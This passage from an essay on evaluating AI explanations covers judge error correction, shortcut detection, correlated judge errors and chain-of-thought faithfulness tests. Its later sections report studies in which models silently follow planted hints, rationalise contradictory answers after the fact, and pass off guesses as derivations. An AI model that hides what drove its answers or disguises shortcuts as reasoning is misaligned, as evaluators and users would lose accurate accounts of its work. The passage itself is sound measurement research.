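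The correction becomes unstable when the judge is poor. In the example, the denominator is 0.70, so a one-point error in the flagged rate moves the result by about 1.4 points. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a denominator of 0.09 for a judge grading one model's biology answers. With that denominator, a one-point error moves the result by about 11 points, and the interval for the model's corrected score covered most of the range from 0% to 100%.

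The formula can also give a negative rate, as it would in the example if the judge flagged fewer than 15 of the 150 explanations. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the same correction, sets negative rates to zero. That is reasonable if the rate is only slightly negative, since chance could explain it. But if the judge flags nothing, the formula has nothing to correct, as *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out about a judge that found no defects in a batch of customer conversations. The evaluator then needs experts to read some of the responses.

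### When the error rates don't carry over

The correction works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the new explanations as on the ones used to test it. It fails on Ren and colleagues' easy questions, where their judge flagged only 2.2% of solutions. Applying the error rates measured on hard questions would give an impossible true rate of −33%, so the judge must make far fewer false alarms on easy questions.

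The judge's sensitivity also depends on the mix of errors. Suppose the judge in the example catches 95% of misassigned mechanisms like B but only 65% of inverted ones like C. A test with equal numbers of each gives a sensitivity of 0.80. If nine in ten of the model's real errors are inversions, the sensitivity on those errors is 0.68, and the corrected rate rises from 28.6% to 34.5%.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) derives the general rule that, even if the judge treats every model alike, the correction can be biased when the new responses include more of the kinds that are easy or hard for it to grade. Taking a majority vote over several runs of the judge doesn't reliably help. If the judge detects a certain kind of inversion only 40% of the time, a majority of three independent runs will detect it about 35% of the time.

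The new model can also change the judge's error rates. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, studied judges that assess code written by successive versions of AI systems. Correcting a new version's score with error rates measured on the old version increased the average error in comparisons between versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

The test explanations should all have correct final answers, because the rate covers only those. Yeadon and colleagues found that giving judges the correct answer raised the share of flawed solutions they caught by 30 percentage points when the final answer was wrong, but there was no sign of improvement when it was right. Sensitivity measured on a mix of right and wrong answers would therefore be too high for the right ones. False alarms can also differ. An expert who checked the judge in *EngTrace* (2025), an engineering benchmark, found that only 7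 of the judge's 15 flags on steps in correct answers marked real errors.

An evaluator can test how much these doubts matter by changing the error rates in the formula. Planted errors are probably easier to catch than natural ones, so the real sensitivity in the example might be 0.60 instead of 0.80. The corrected rate would then be 40%, and sound accuracy would be 45%.

The correction also treats the experts' grades as the truth. If the experts share a mistake about the mechanism, a larger sample won't reveal it.

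### How uncertain the result is

Even if the error rates carry over, 28.6% is only an estimate. Different questions would have produced a different flagged rate, and different test explanations would have produced different values for sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues combine these sources of uncertainty in one standard error:

Standard error = √[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − t)² × q(1 − q)/m₀ + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + q − 1)

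Here f is the flagged rate, t the corrected rate, s the sensitivity and q the specificity. The judge graded n explanations of correct answers, and the expert-graded test contained m₀ sound and m₁ unsound explanations. With n = 150 and m₀ = m₁ = 50, the standard error is 7.3 points, so the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus about 14 points. With Lee and colleagues' adjustments for small samples, the interval runs from about 13% to 43%. The corresponding interval for sound accuracy, including the uncertainty in the 75%, is about 42% to 66%.

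An evaluator who ignored the judge's errors would report 30% with an interval of only 23% to 38%. Even with unlimited questions, an interval that accounts for those errors would extend about 10 points either way, because the judge's error rates are estimated from only 100 explanations.

It may be better to have experts grade a random sample of the model's own correct answers. Prediction-powered inference combines these grades with the judge's, using the sample to estimate the judge's average error. Suppose experts grade a random 50 of the 150 explanations and find 15 unsound, while the judge flags 16 of the same 50. The judge's rate is then 2 points too high. If it flagged 29% of the other 100, the simplest version of the method subtracts 2 points and estimates that 27% of the explanations are unsound. A refined version gives the judge's grades less weight when they correlate poorly with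 the experts' grades.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen formula in large samples. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many expert grades the combination is worth:

Effective grades = expert grades / [1 − r² × (1 − expert grades / all responses)]

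Here r is the correlation between the judge's grades and the experts'. In the example, r² is about 0.48, so combining 50 expert grades with the judge's grades gives an estimate about as precise as 73 expert grades alone would. The table compares the approaches, using simple large-sample formulas.

| What the experts grade | Expert grades | 95% interval, either side |
|---|---|---|
| 50 sound and 50 unsound test explanations, to correct the judge | 100 | 14 points |
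| A random 50 of the 150 correct answers, without the judge | 50 | 13 points |
| The same 50, combined with the judge's grades | 50 | 10 points |
| All 150 correct answers | 150 | 7 points |

For a single model, the separate test set is the worst use of the experts' time, but the evaluator can reuse it for other models as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. It also doesn't need to contain the same share of unsound explanations as the new responses, because the formula uses the two error rates separately. Prediction-powered inference, by contrast, needs a random sample of the responses being scored. Arawjo recommends at least 30 expert grades per model and an r² of at least 0.4, and advises against using the judge if r² is below 0.2.

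Neither correction helps much when errors are very rare, because nearly all of the judge's flags are then false alarms. In that case, experts should read the flagged responses and a random sample of the rest.

The intervals above also treat the 150 responses as independent. If they were five attempts at each of 30 questions, the intervals would be too narrow, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes on the same question. Yeadon and colleagues, who had three solutions per question, dealt with this by bootstrapping, which meant drawing whole questions at random, with repeats, and recalculating the result 2,000 times to see how much it varied. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* also draws new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity each time, to include the judge's errors. Arawjo's simulations suggest that bootstrap intervals are usually too narrow with fewer than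 100 items, so an evaluator with 30 questions should treat them with caution.

### What to report

High agreement between the judge and the experts is not a reason to skip the correction. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 produced a statistically significant difference about 37% of the time when there was none, instead of the intended 5%. The following list draws on checklists by Arawjo and Fiedler, and on Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. A report should state:

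- **The counts.** Give the number of questions, correct answers and flagged explanations, and the number of responses in each combination of right or wrong answer and sound or unsound explanation. If experts or the judge graded only the correct answers, say so.
- **The scoring rule.** List the essential items and explain what makes an explanation unsound.
- **Unclear verdicts.** If the judge couldn't decide on 6 of the 150 explanations, counting them all as sound gives a flagged rate of 30%, and counting them all as unsound gives 34%. Report both.
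- **The judge.** Give its exact version, instructions and settings, and explain what the software does with a verdict it can't read. In one of Yang, Hou and Yang's experiments, an unreadable first verdict counted as a vote for response A, and they had kept no record of how often this happened.
- **The expert grades.** Say who the experts were, how well they agreed, how many explanations they graded and how the evaluator chose these. Confirm that nobody used the same explanations to improve the judge's instructions, because that would make its errors look rarer than they are.
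- **The judge's error rates.** Give sensitivity and specificity on correct answers, with intervals, and say which models and questions they come from.
- **The results.** Give raw accuracy, the flagged rate, the corrected unsound-when-correct rate and sound accuracy. Name the correction method and say which sources of uncertainty the intervals include.
- **The effect of different error rates.** Show how the result changes if the judge misses more errors than the test suggested. If the conclusion changes too, make a weaker claim.

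## Comparing several models on the same questions

Excluding correct answers that relied on a shortcut can change which model ranks first. In Ren and colleagues' August 2026 study of solution hacking, GPT-5.5 answered 48.1% of the questions correctly and Kimi K3 answered 46.9%. Without the shortcut answers, Kimi K3 led by 41.7% to 38.0%. Whether that reversal is real depends on how well the study's judge recognises shortcuts, and whether it does so equally well for both models.

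### What counts as a shortcut

Ren and colleagues use three tests to decide whether a shortcut, such as a search, a guess or a remembered formula, makes a correct solution a hack:

- The shortcut has to replace a step that the question tests. Guessing an incidental value doesn't count.
- It has to bypass the ability in question. A different but legitimate method is not a hack.
- The remaining reasoning has to fall short of establishing the answer, for example by showing only that one candidate fits.

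The same technique can therefore be acceptable in one solution and a hack in another. Trying out possible roots of an equation is fine if the solver covers every possibility, but not if the solver stops at the first value that fits one condition.

In one chemistry question, a model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulphate, Tl₂SO₄, calculated that this compound is 81% thallium, and stopped without working out the figures for the nitrate (77%) or the carbonate (87%). The researchers count this as a hack because the model used the percentage only to check a guess. They contrast it with a solution to a similar question. That solution first turned the data into an equation relating the masses of the salt's two parts, then tried iron and used the equation to rule out the other candidates.

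Every step in the thallium solution is true, so checking for false claims would not show whether the explanation is sound. That depends on which salts the question allows. The match is enough to support the answer if the only candidates are the sulphate, nitrate and carbonate, but not if the salt could contain any negative ion. Hydrogen phosphate has almost the same mass as sulphate, so its thallium salt would also be about 81% metal.

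An explanation can also be unsound without being a shortcut. Response B to the ethyl acetate question attempts the reasoning that the question tests, working through a mechanism step by step, but it has hydroxide attack the wrong carbon.

The two measures overlap, but neither can replace the other. Ren and colleagues ran an ordinary step checker on correct solutions. It found no error in 14.7% of the 109 solutions that used a shortcut, and it reported an error in 53.0% of the 117 that did not use one.

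### Three hundred expert labels and eleven models

To find out what experts consider a shortcut, the researchers collected solutions to hard problems by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Experts with doctorates labelled 300 of them: 101 in mathematics, 100 in physics and 99 in chemistry. Each solution had one expert, who labelled it and later reviewed the label. The experts found shortcuts in 45.9% of the mathematics solutions, 26.5% of the physics solutions and 33.0% of the chemistry solutions. These rates include solutions with wrong answers, because the experts judged the method separately from the result.

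A panel of the same three models judges each solution by majority vote. It receives the problem and the solution but not the reference answer. No model judges its own work, so when a panel member wrote the solution, the other two must both flag it. The panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of solutions. Agreement was 75.7% on the 180 solutions the researchers had used to refine the instructions and 75.0% on the 120 they had held back.

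The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to common textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Part of this rise comes from the choice of models, since the two harder sets include solutions from weak models such as GPT-4.1. With only the strongest current model from each family, the rates still rose steeply, from 2.2% to 16.1% and 26.3%.

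The table gives the results for the competition and exam questions together. The middle column is the share of each model's correct answers that the panel flagged.

| Model | Correct | Flagged among correct | Correct and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.8% | 37.5% |
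| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 19.5% | 30.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 28.8% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

Ren and colleagues write that the share of correct answers that are flagged rises steeply as models get weaker. This fits the bottom two rows of the table better than the rest. GPT-5.2 got fewer than half as many answers right as GPT-5.5, but a slightly smaller share of its correct answers was flagged.

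### Are the rates too low?

The researchers call all these rates lower bounds, but the panel's high miss rate doesn't guarantee that. Chemistry is the clearest example.

Experts found shortcuts in 33.0% of the chemistry solutions, the panel flagged 30.9%, and the panel's recall was 0.44. These figures fit 97 solutions, divided as follows:

| | Panel flags | Panel passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
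| Expert finds a shortcut | 14 | 18 | 32 |
| Expert finds none | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| **Total** | 30 | 67 | 97 |

The panel wrongly flagged 16 of 65 solutions, a false-alarm rate of nearly 25%, and experts confirmed fewer than half of its flags. The panel's total of 30 flags was close to the experts' 32 only because its false alarms nearly offset its misses.

A judge this weak can't reliably detect small differences between models. The correction formula that Lee and colleagues use divides by recall minus the false-alarm rate, a difference of only 0.19 here. If the panel flagged 34% of solutions instead of 31%, the corrected rate would rise from 33% to about 49%.

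As with the panel's overall error rates, the flagged share is too low only if more than about 30% of solutions contain shortcuts. The rate in the expert sample is just above that, but the researchers deliberately chose a sample with extra suspicious cases. An early version of the judge had flagged 107 of its 300 solutions, a larger share than in the full collection.

The error rates probably don't carry over to the full collection. The panel flagged only 7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's chemistry solutions, which would be impossible if it wrongly flagged a quarter of the clean ones. The sample's error rate may be higher because it included extra solutions that the early judge had rated suspicious, and some of these were clean solutions that the panel was also likely to flag. Gemini's rate may also be lower because Gemini belongs to the panel, so both of the other members had to vote to flag its work.

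A separate calculation supports the claim better. Experts found shortcuts in 46% of the chemistry solutions that the early judge had flagged and in 30% of those it had passed. Ren and colleagues applied rates like these to all the solutions by the three models in the expert sample, which raised their estimate of the shortcut rate in chemistry from about 21% to 38%. Because this method corrects for the extra flagged solutions in the sample, the result is fairly good evidence that the early judge's rates were too low for those three models taken together. The experts did not label any solutions by the other eight models.

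Some of the missed shortcuts were hard to see without redoing the work. One model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The early judge accepted this, but an expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1867. The experts may have made mistakes too, but each solution has only one label, so there is no way to tell how often.

### Does the ranking survive?

If the panel makes the same mistakes on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, correcting for them changes both scores but leaves Kimi K3 ahead. The order is in doubt if the panel's mistakes differ between the two models. Assuming the figure for Kimi K3 is right, the models would tie if shortcuts occurred in 13% of GPT-5.5's correct answers instead of the 21% that the panel flagged. About 37% of GPT-5.5's flags would then have to be wrong. That is plausible, since about a third of all flags were wrong in the expert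 sample, but almost none of Kimi K3's flags could be wrong.

A judge can grade one model's answers more accurately than another's, and the difference can be large enough to reverse their ranking. Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but Mistral Large, acting as judge, put it 12.7 points behind. The judge's grades were little more accurate than chance for Gemma's answers and considerably more accurate for Qwen's. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates made the result worse, putting Gemma 33.0 points behind with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Using expert grades for each model separately put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, which overstated its lead.

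Missing answers are another problem. Kimi K3 gave no response to 7.2% of the questions. The percentages appear to leave out missing responses, since the table covers 3,528 solutions and eleven models answering about 336 questions each would have produced nearly 3,700. If missing responses counted as wrong, Kimi K3's accuracy would fall to about 43.5%, and its share of answers that are correct without a shortcut would fall to about 38.7%. Its lead over GPT-5.5 on the second measure would shrink from 3.7 points to 0.7, assuming that GPT-5.5 answered everything. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which failed to respond to 22.7% of the questions, would drop from third to sixth in raw accuracy.

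Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from fifth place to second when flagged answers are removed, but the panel's voting rule favours it, because its answers need two flags out of two, which are harder to get than two out of three. The evidence for a decline from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 is stronger. A single judge from another company flagged 20.4% of Opus 4.7's solutions and 35.2% of Opus 4.8's, and every other judge the researchers tried also flagged Opus 4.8 more often.

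### Telling models not to take shortcuts

If a model can derive an answer properly but tends to guess instead, forbidding guesses should produce more good solutions. Ren and colleagues tested four instructions of this kind. The strictest required the model to name its method before starting, mark each key step as derived or guessed, and decline to answer if any key step was a guess.

On a difficult set of mathematics problems, the strongest instruction reduced accuracy from 50.6% to 37.3%, and the models declined to answer 27.3% of the questions. The share of questions answered correctly without a shortcut fell less, from 41.2% to 35.2%. The researchers conclude that much of the lost score had come from shortcuts, and answers flagged for shortcuts do account for a little over half of the loss (7.3 of 13.3 points). The other 6.0 points were unflagged correct answers. The researchers' detailed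 results for mathematics show a smaller drop in unflagged correct answers, from 41.8% to 40.6%, so it isn't clear how many good solutions the instruction suppresses.

The instruction also changed the ranking. Across all three subjects, Claude Opus 4.7 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 51.0% to 50.0% with the ordinary prompt. With the strictest instruction, Claude trailed by 34.8% to 46.7%, mainly because it declined far more questions. If an evaluator adjusts the prompt for one model and not for another, the difference in their scores may therefore come from the prompt.

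A milder instruction, which allowed a search if the model showed that the search was complete, looks more useful for comparisons. Accuracy across the three subjects fell only from 41.5% to 39.8%, and the share of correct answers without a shortcut barely changed (34.7% before and 35.1% after).

### A procedure for comparing models

These problems suggest a few rules for comparing explanations:

1. Give every model the same questions, prompt, tools and number of attempts. Count a missing response as a wrong answer, and report how many there were.
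2. Use the same rubric and the same independent judge for every model.
3. Have experts grade a random sample of each model's correct answers, so that the judge's errors on one model don't distort the comparison with another.
4. Compare the models question by question before comparing their averages.

The last rule makes the comparison more precise at no extra cost. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends it in general, because two models tend to find the same questions hard. For models A and B:

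Variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The more their results on individual questions rise and fall together, the larger the covariance and the smaller the uncertainty.

Suppose that, out of 336 questions, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 both gave a sound correct answer to 104, only Kimi K3 did so for 36, and only GPT-5.5 for 24. This split is invented, but it gives totals close to the published ones. Only the 60 questions on which the models differ affect the comparison:

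Standard error = √[36 + 24 − (36 − 24)²/336] / 336 = 2.3 points

Kimi K3 leads by 12 questions, or 3.6 points, with a 95% interval of about ±4.5 points. Treating the two scores as coming from different questions would widen the interval to ±7.4 points. Either way, it includes zero, even before allowing for the judge's mistakes.

Comparing many models means testing many pairs (55 for eleven models), and some differences will look significant by chance. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models and found that testing every pair at the usual 5% level produced at least one false difference 19% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of pairs, reduced this to 4%. With six real models and 1,497 shared questions, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before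 the correction and three after it. An evaluator who cares about one particular pair can avoid most of this correction by naming that pair in advance.

Unsound-when-correct rates are hard to compare across models because each model's rate covers only the questions it answered correctly, and these differ between models. Suppose models P and Q both answer the same 60 questions correctly, with 6 unsound explanations each. P also answers 20 harder questions correctly, 10 of them with unsound explanations. P's rate is 16 out of 80, or 20%, while Q's is 6 out of 60, or 10%. P looks less trustworthy, even though it did just as well on the shared questions and gave 64 correct answers with sound explanations, compared with Q's 54.

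The evaluator should therefore report the rate on questions that both models answered correctly, along with sound accuracy on all questions. Questions that both models get right will be easier than average, so the first figure can't replace the second.

### Same answer, different mechanism

Comparing models also helps find errors. Suppose five models all answer "acetate and ethanol" to the ethyl acetate question. Three say that hydroxide attacks the carbonyl carbon, one says that it attacks the ethyl carbon, and one says that the carbonyl carbon attacks hydroxide. These accounts contradict one another, so at least two of the five explanations must be wrong. An evaluator who knows no chemistry can see this and send the question to an expert.

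The evaluator should group the responses by the mechanism they describe: what attacks, what it attacks and which bond breaks. A model judge can extract these details. The expert then decides which groups are acceptable, but someone still has to check each response for unexpected false claims.

Grouping explanations by shared words or general similarity works badly. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, had six models answer 150 medical exam questions and list the clinical concepts behind each answer. Two models gave the same answer 81% of the time on average, but their lists overlapped by only 9% (concepts on both lists divided by all the concepts on either). When one model answered the same question repeatedly, its own lists overlapped by only 3% to 14%. Much of the difference between models may therefore come from wording or from which concepts they happened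 to mention, rather than from different reasoning.

The opposite error is more dangerous for reaction mechanisms. Response C uses almost the same words as A and differs only in which reactant attacks, so a similarity score would probably group them together. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (Shukla, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) proposes splitting each explanation into separate claims and checking whether each claim implies its counterpart in the other explanation, partly because similarity scores can place contradictory claims close together. The proposal covers mathematics and has no published results yet.

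Different explanations don't always conflict. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) includes a case in which every response reaches the same answer, some by supporting it directly and others by eliminating the alternatives, and both approaches can be sound. Such variety is common. In *RareLens* (2026), a study of rare diseases, the models' explanations of a patient's risk fell into an average of six distinct lines of reasoning per case. If every difference were sent to an expert, the expert would have to review nearly every case.

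Different explanations for the same answer can even be a good sign. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, had five versions of one model, each with a different point of view, decide whether to remove each of 600 online posts. Human reviewers disagreed least about the posts on which the five versions reached the same verdict for different reasons. But those reasons can be compatible, since a post can break two rules at once. When one ester molecule reacts with hydroxide to release a single alcohol molecule, the reaction can't break both of the bonds in question, so explanations that name different bonds can't both be right. The evaluator should send explanations to experts only when they can't all be true of the same case.

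Cases where models give the same reasons but different answers are also worth checking. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes two models that both read a mammogram as normal. One, MedGemma, chose the category for a normal result, consistent with its reading. The other chose the category for an incomplete examination that needs more images. This contradicted its own reading but matched the answer key, so answer-only grading marked it correct and MedGemma wrong.

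### When every model makes the same mistake

If all five models say that hydroxide attacks the ethyl carbon, comparing them reveals no disagreement. Their agreement would be strong evidence for the claim if they made mistakes independently, but models trained on similar texts can share a misconception.

Studies of juries, in which several models judge the same item and vote, show how large this effect can be. They usually report how many independent judges would provide as much information as the jury:

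Effective votes = judges / [1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation of their errors]

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some items are ambiguous, so a verdict that differs from the majority view isn't always a mistake, but the models were equivalent to only 2.0 votes on another test with definite answers. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

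Better judges still tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate at choosing the better of two responses. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges together were worth 1.4 independent votes. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

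The same arithmetic applies to models that explain reactions. Suppose two models each give an unsound explanation for 8% of the questions. If their errors were independent, both would be unsound on 0.64%. With a correlation of 0.56, both would be unsound on 4.8%, so when one model's explanation is unsound, the other's has about a 60% chance of being unsound too. The real correlation for mechanisms could be higher or lower, since the jury studies measured verdicts, not explanations.

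Choosing models from different companies helps less than it might seem. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product descriptions, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Kohli found a much smaller gap, and Hossain and colleagues found almost none between leading models. Adding five weaker open models to six leading ones raised the jury's effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8 on one test, but the larger jury was still slightly less accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. Asking one judge repeatedly usually helps even less. Yang, Hou and Yang found that voting five times instead of once raised a small Qwen model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

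Because judges share errors, an evaluator who has ten judges grade 100 explanations has 100 observations, not 1,000. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of their comparisons, the difference was significant when they counted every vote separately but not when they counted each item once.

Experts therefore need to read some of the cases in which every model gives the same mechanism. A random sample is enough to put an upper limit on how often these explanations are unsound. If an expert reads 30 such cases and finds no unsound explanations, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%. After 100 cases with none, the limit falls to about 3%.

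## Testing whether the stated reason produced the answer

An expert can confirm that response A correctly describes how hydroxide splits ethyl acetate, but not that the model used this mechanism to find the products. An explanation is faithful if it describes what led the model to its answer. To test this, an evaluator has to change something that could affect the answer and see what happens to the answer and the explanation.

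### Different routes to the same response

Suppose a model has memorised the rule that an ester and hydroxide give an alcohol and the salt of an acid. It can name acetate and ethanol from the rule alone, then write out A's mechanism because textbooks print it alongside the rule. The explanation is sound, and a student can learn from it. But the model didn't use the mechanism to choose the products, so A is little evidence that it could work out what happens to diethyl sulphate, where a different bond breaks.

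Suppose the model writes C, in which the carbonyl carbon attacks hydroxide. The mistake may have arisen only when the model wrote the explanation. Its hidden reasoning may have the electrons moving the right way, or it may have found the products without any written working, as Mang and colleagues' small model often could. A simple check is to ask the model several times, in new conversations, which reactant donates the electrons. If it always names hydroxide, it can correctly identify the electron donor, which C gets wrong, though it may not have used that fact to answer the original question.

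### Planting a hint

In a hint test, the evaluator adds a cue unrelated to the subject of the question. The evaluator first asks the question several times without the cue, to learn how often the answer changes by chance, and then asks it with the cue.

For ethyl acetate, the hint could be "A professor thinks the products are acetic acid and ethoxide." If a model that always answered "acetate and ethanol" without the hint gives the professor's answer with it, the hint very probably caused the change. A faithful explanation would mention the professor. The model might instead write D, which describes the reaction correctly but stops one step early. A grader would call that explanation sound, although it leaves out what changed the answer.

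In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind, which *Reasoning for No Reason* summarises. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with hints pointing to wrong answers. The hints took six forms, from a user's opinion to a claim that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When a model chose the hinted answer, another model checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude's mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. These hints gave the answer outright, so the models could use them without reasoning. A model might find it harder to leave a hint out of its chain of thought if it had to reason through the hint to get the answer.

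In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, including Qwen3.5-27B and MiniMax-M2.5. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the answers that the hint had influenced. Small differences between models mean little, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall acknowledgment rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

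The result also depends on which text the grader reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for mentions of the hint in 10,506 cases where it had influenced the answer. The hidden reasoning mentioned it in 88% of them and the visible answer in 33%. A grader who sees only the visible explanation can show that it is incomplete, but not that the hidden reasoning also omitted the hint. The search used keywords, so it also counted reasoning that mentioned the hint without relying on it.

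If the model follows the hint without mentioning it, the explanation omits something that changed the answer. If the model mentions the hint, it has reported that influence, but the rest of the explanation may still be unfaithful. If the answer doesn't change, the test provides no evidence about faithfulness.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that such tests will stop working as models become harder to mislead. That had not yet happened with Young's models. Judging by the number of runs, each model answered each question once without a hint and six times with one, so hints changed the answer in about 29% of the hinted runs.

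### Asking the question both ways round

Another test uses two questions that can't have the same answer. The evaluator could ask whether putting fluorine on the acetate side of ethyl acetate speeds up its reaction with hydroxide, and ask in a separate conversation whether it slows the reaction down. The correct answer is yes to the first question and no to the second.

Suppose the model says yes to both questions. It justifies the first answer by saying that fluorine makes the carbonyl carbon more electron-poor, and the second by saying that bulky fluorine atoms block the attack. On its own, the first response is a correct answer with a sound explanation. But the model also says yes to the second question, where the correct answer is no, so the argument about electrons probably didn't decide its first answer.

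*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, a 2025 study presented at ICML in 2026, found this pattern in ordinary questions without hints. The researchers asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models consistently said yes to both or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate was as high as 13% for models in commercial use, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on. The researchers call this implicit post-hoc rationalisation and attribute it to a bias toward yes or no, though they consider their evidence for that cause preliminary.

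A single contradiction could be a random slip, so the evaluator should ask each question several times. If the contradiction persists, something the explanations don't mention is influencing the answers. Consistent answers are weaker evidence, because a model that had memorised the effect of fluorine would get both questions right whatever explanation it wrote. The test needs many questions when contradictions are rare. At DeepSeek-R1's rate, an evaluator would need about 270 pairs to expect one.

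### Altering the reasoning

An evaluator can also change a step in the model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. In the ethyl acetate example, the evaluator might change the step so that hydroxide attacks the ethyl carbon. Both versions give the same products, so the evaluator should ask where the hydroxide's labelled oxygen ends up. It ends up in acetate if the model follows the original step and in ethanol if it follows the altered one.

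In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted text into the reasoning of three open-weight models. They used 50 questions that asked for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without inserted text, DeepSeek-R1 included the expected item, such as Einstein, 99.7% of the time. This fell to 43.6% when the inserted text gave a plausible reason to leave the item out, and to 26.4% when the reason was hatred of humans. The two Qwen models included the item less than 15% of the time with either kind of reason. When they asked DeepSeek-R1 why the item was missing, it gave the inserted reason in 35% of the plausible cases and 5% of the hateful ones.

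This shows that written reasoning can change an answer and that a later explanation may not mention that reasoning. But the inserted text specified what the models should leave out, and the questions had no single correct answer. A false step in a reaction mechanism may have less effect, because the model can also draw on whatever chemistry it has learned.

In *Auditing Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness for Trustworthy AI*, Saffarini planted errors in the reasoning of eleven models on 30 problems. The models followed the altered steps in 56.1% of trials, and the newest models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5, did so in 67% to 69%. However, the prompt asked for one answer that followed the given reasoning and another worked out from scratch. The test therefore measures whether a model can follow an altered argument on request more than whether it normally depends on its own reasoning.

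An answer stated at the end of the reasoning can distort the results. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, altered the last third of worked solutions to school mathematics problems and gave them to a small model, Qwen 2.5-3B. Its accuracy fell by 76 points when the solutions ended with a line stating the answer, but by only 4 points when Garcia removed that line. The model had mostly copied the stated answer. Larger models did this less. When correct reasoning ended with a wrong answer line, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the wrong answer only about 1% of the time.

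Garcia recommends three controls that would also suit a chemistry test: checking how often the model is right without any supplied reasoning, noting where the reasoning states the answer, and altering steps at every position instead of only one.

If the answer changes as the altered step implies, the model's answer can depend on that step. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret because the model may have ignored the step, corrected it, or already reached the answer from the question alone.

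### Cutting the reasoning short

Truncation removes the end of the model's reasoning and makes the model answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer as it did with the full reasoning, it didn't need the later steps to reach that answer.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, did this with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the model's final answer from activity inside the network. For comparison, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether the text of the same partial reasoning indicated a final answer.

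On MMLU-Redux, a set of general-knowledge questions that mostly require recall, the probe could predict the answer long before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe and Gemini improved at more similar rates. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between these rates. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the contrast between the two datasets was weaker, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

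The ethyl acetate question is closer to the recall questions. A strong model can probably recall "acetate and ethanol" before it writes the first step, so a false step in its mechanism is weak evidence of how it found the products.

When the correct answer appears only late in the reasoning, writing the reasoning probably helped the model. But truncation can't show whether the meaning of the steps helped, or only the extra computation the model performs as it writes more text.

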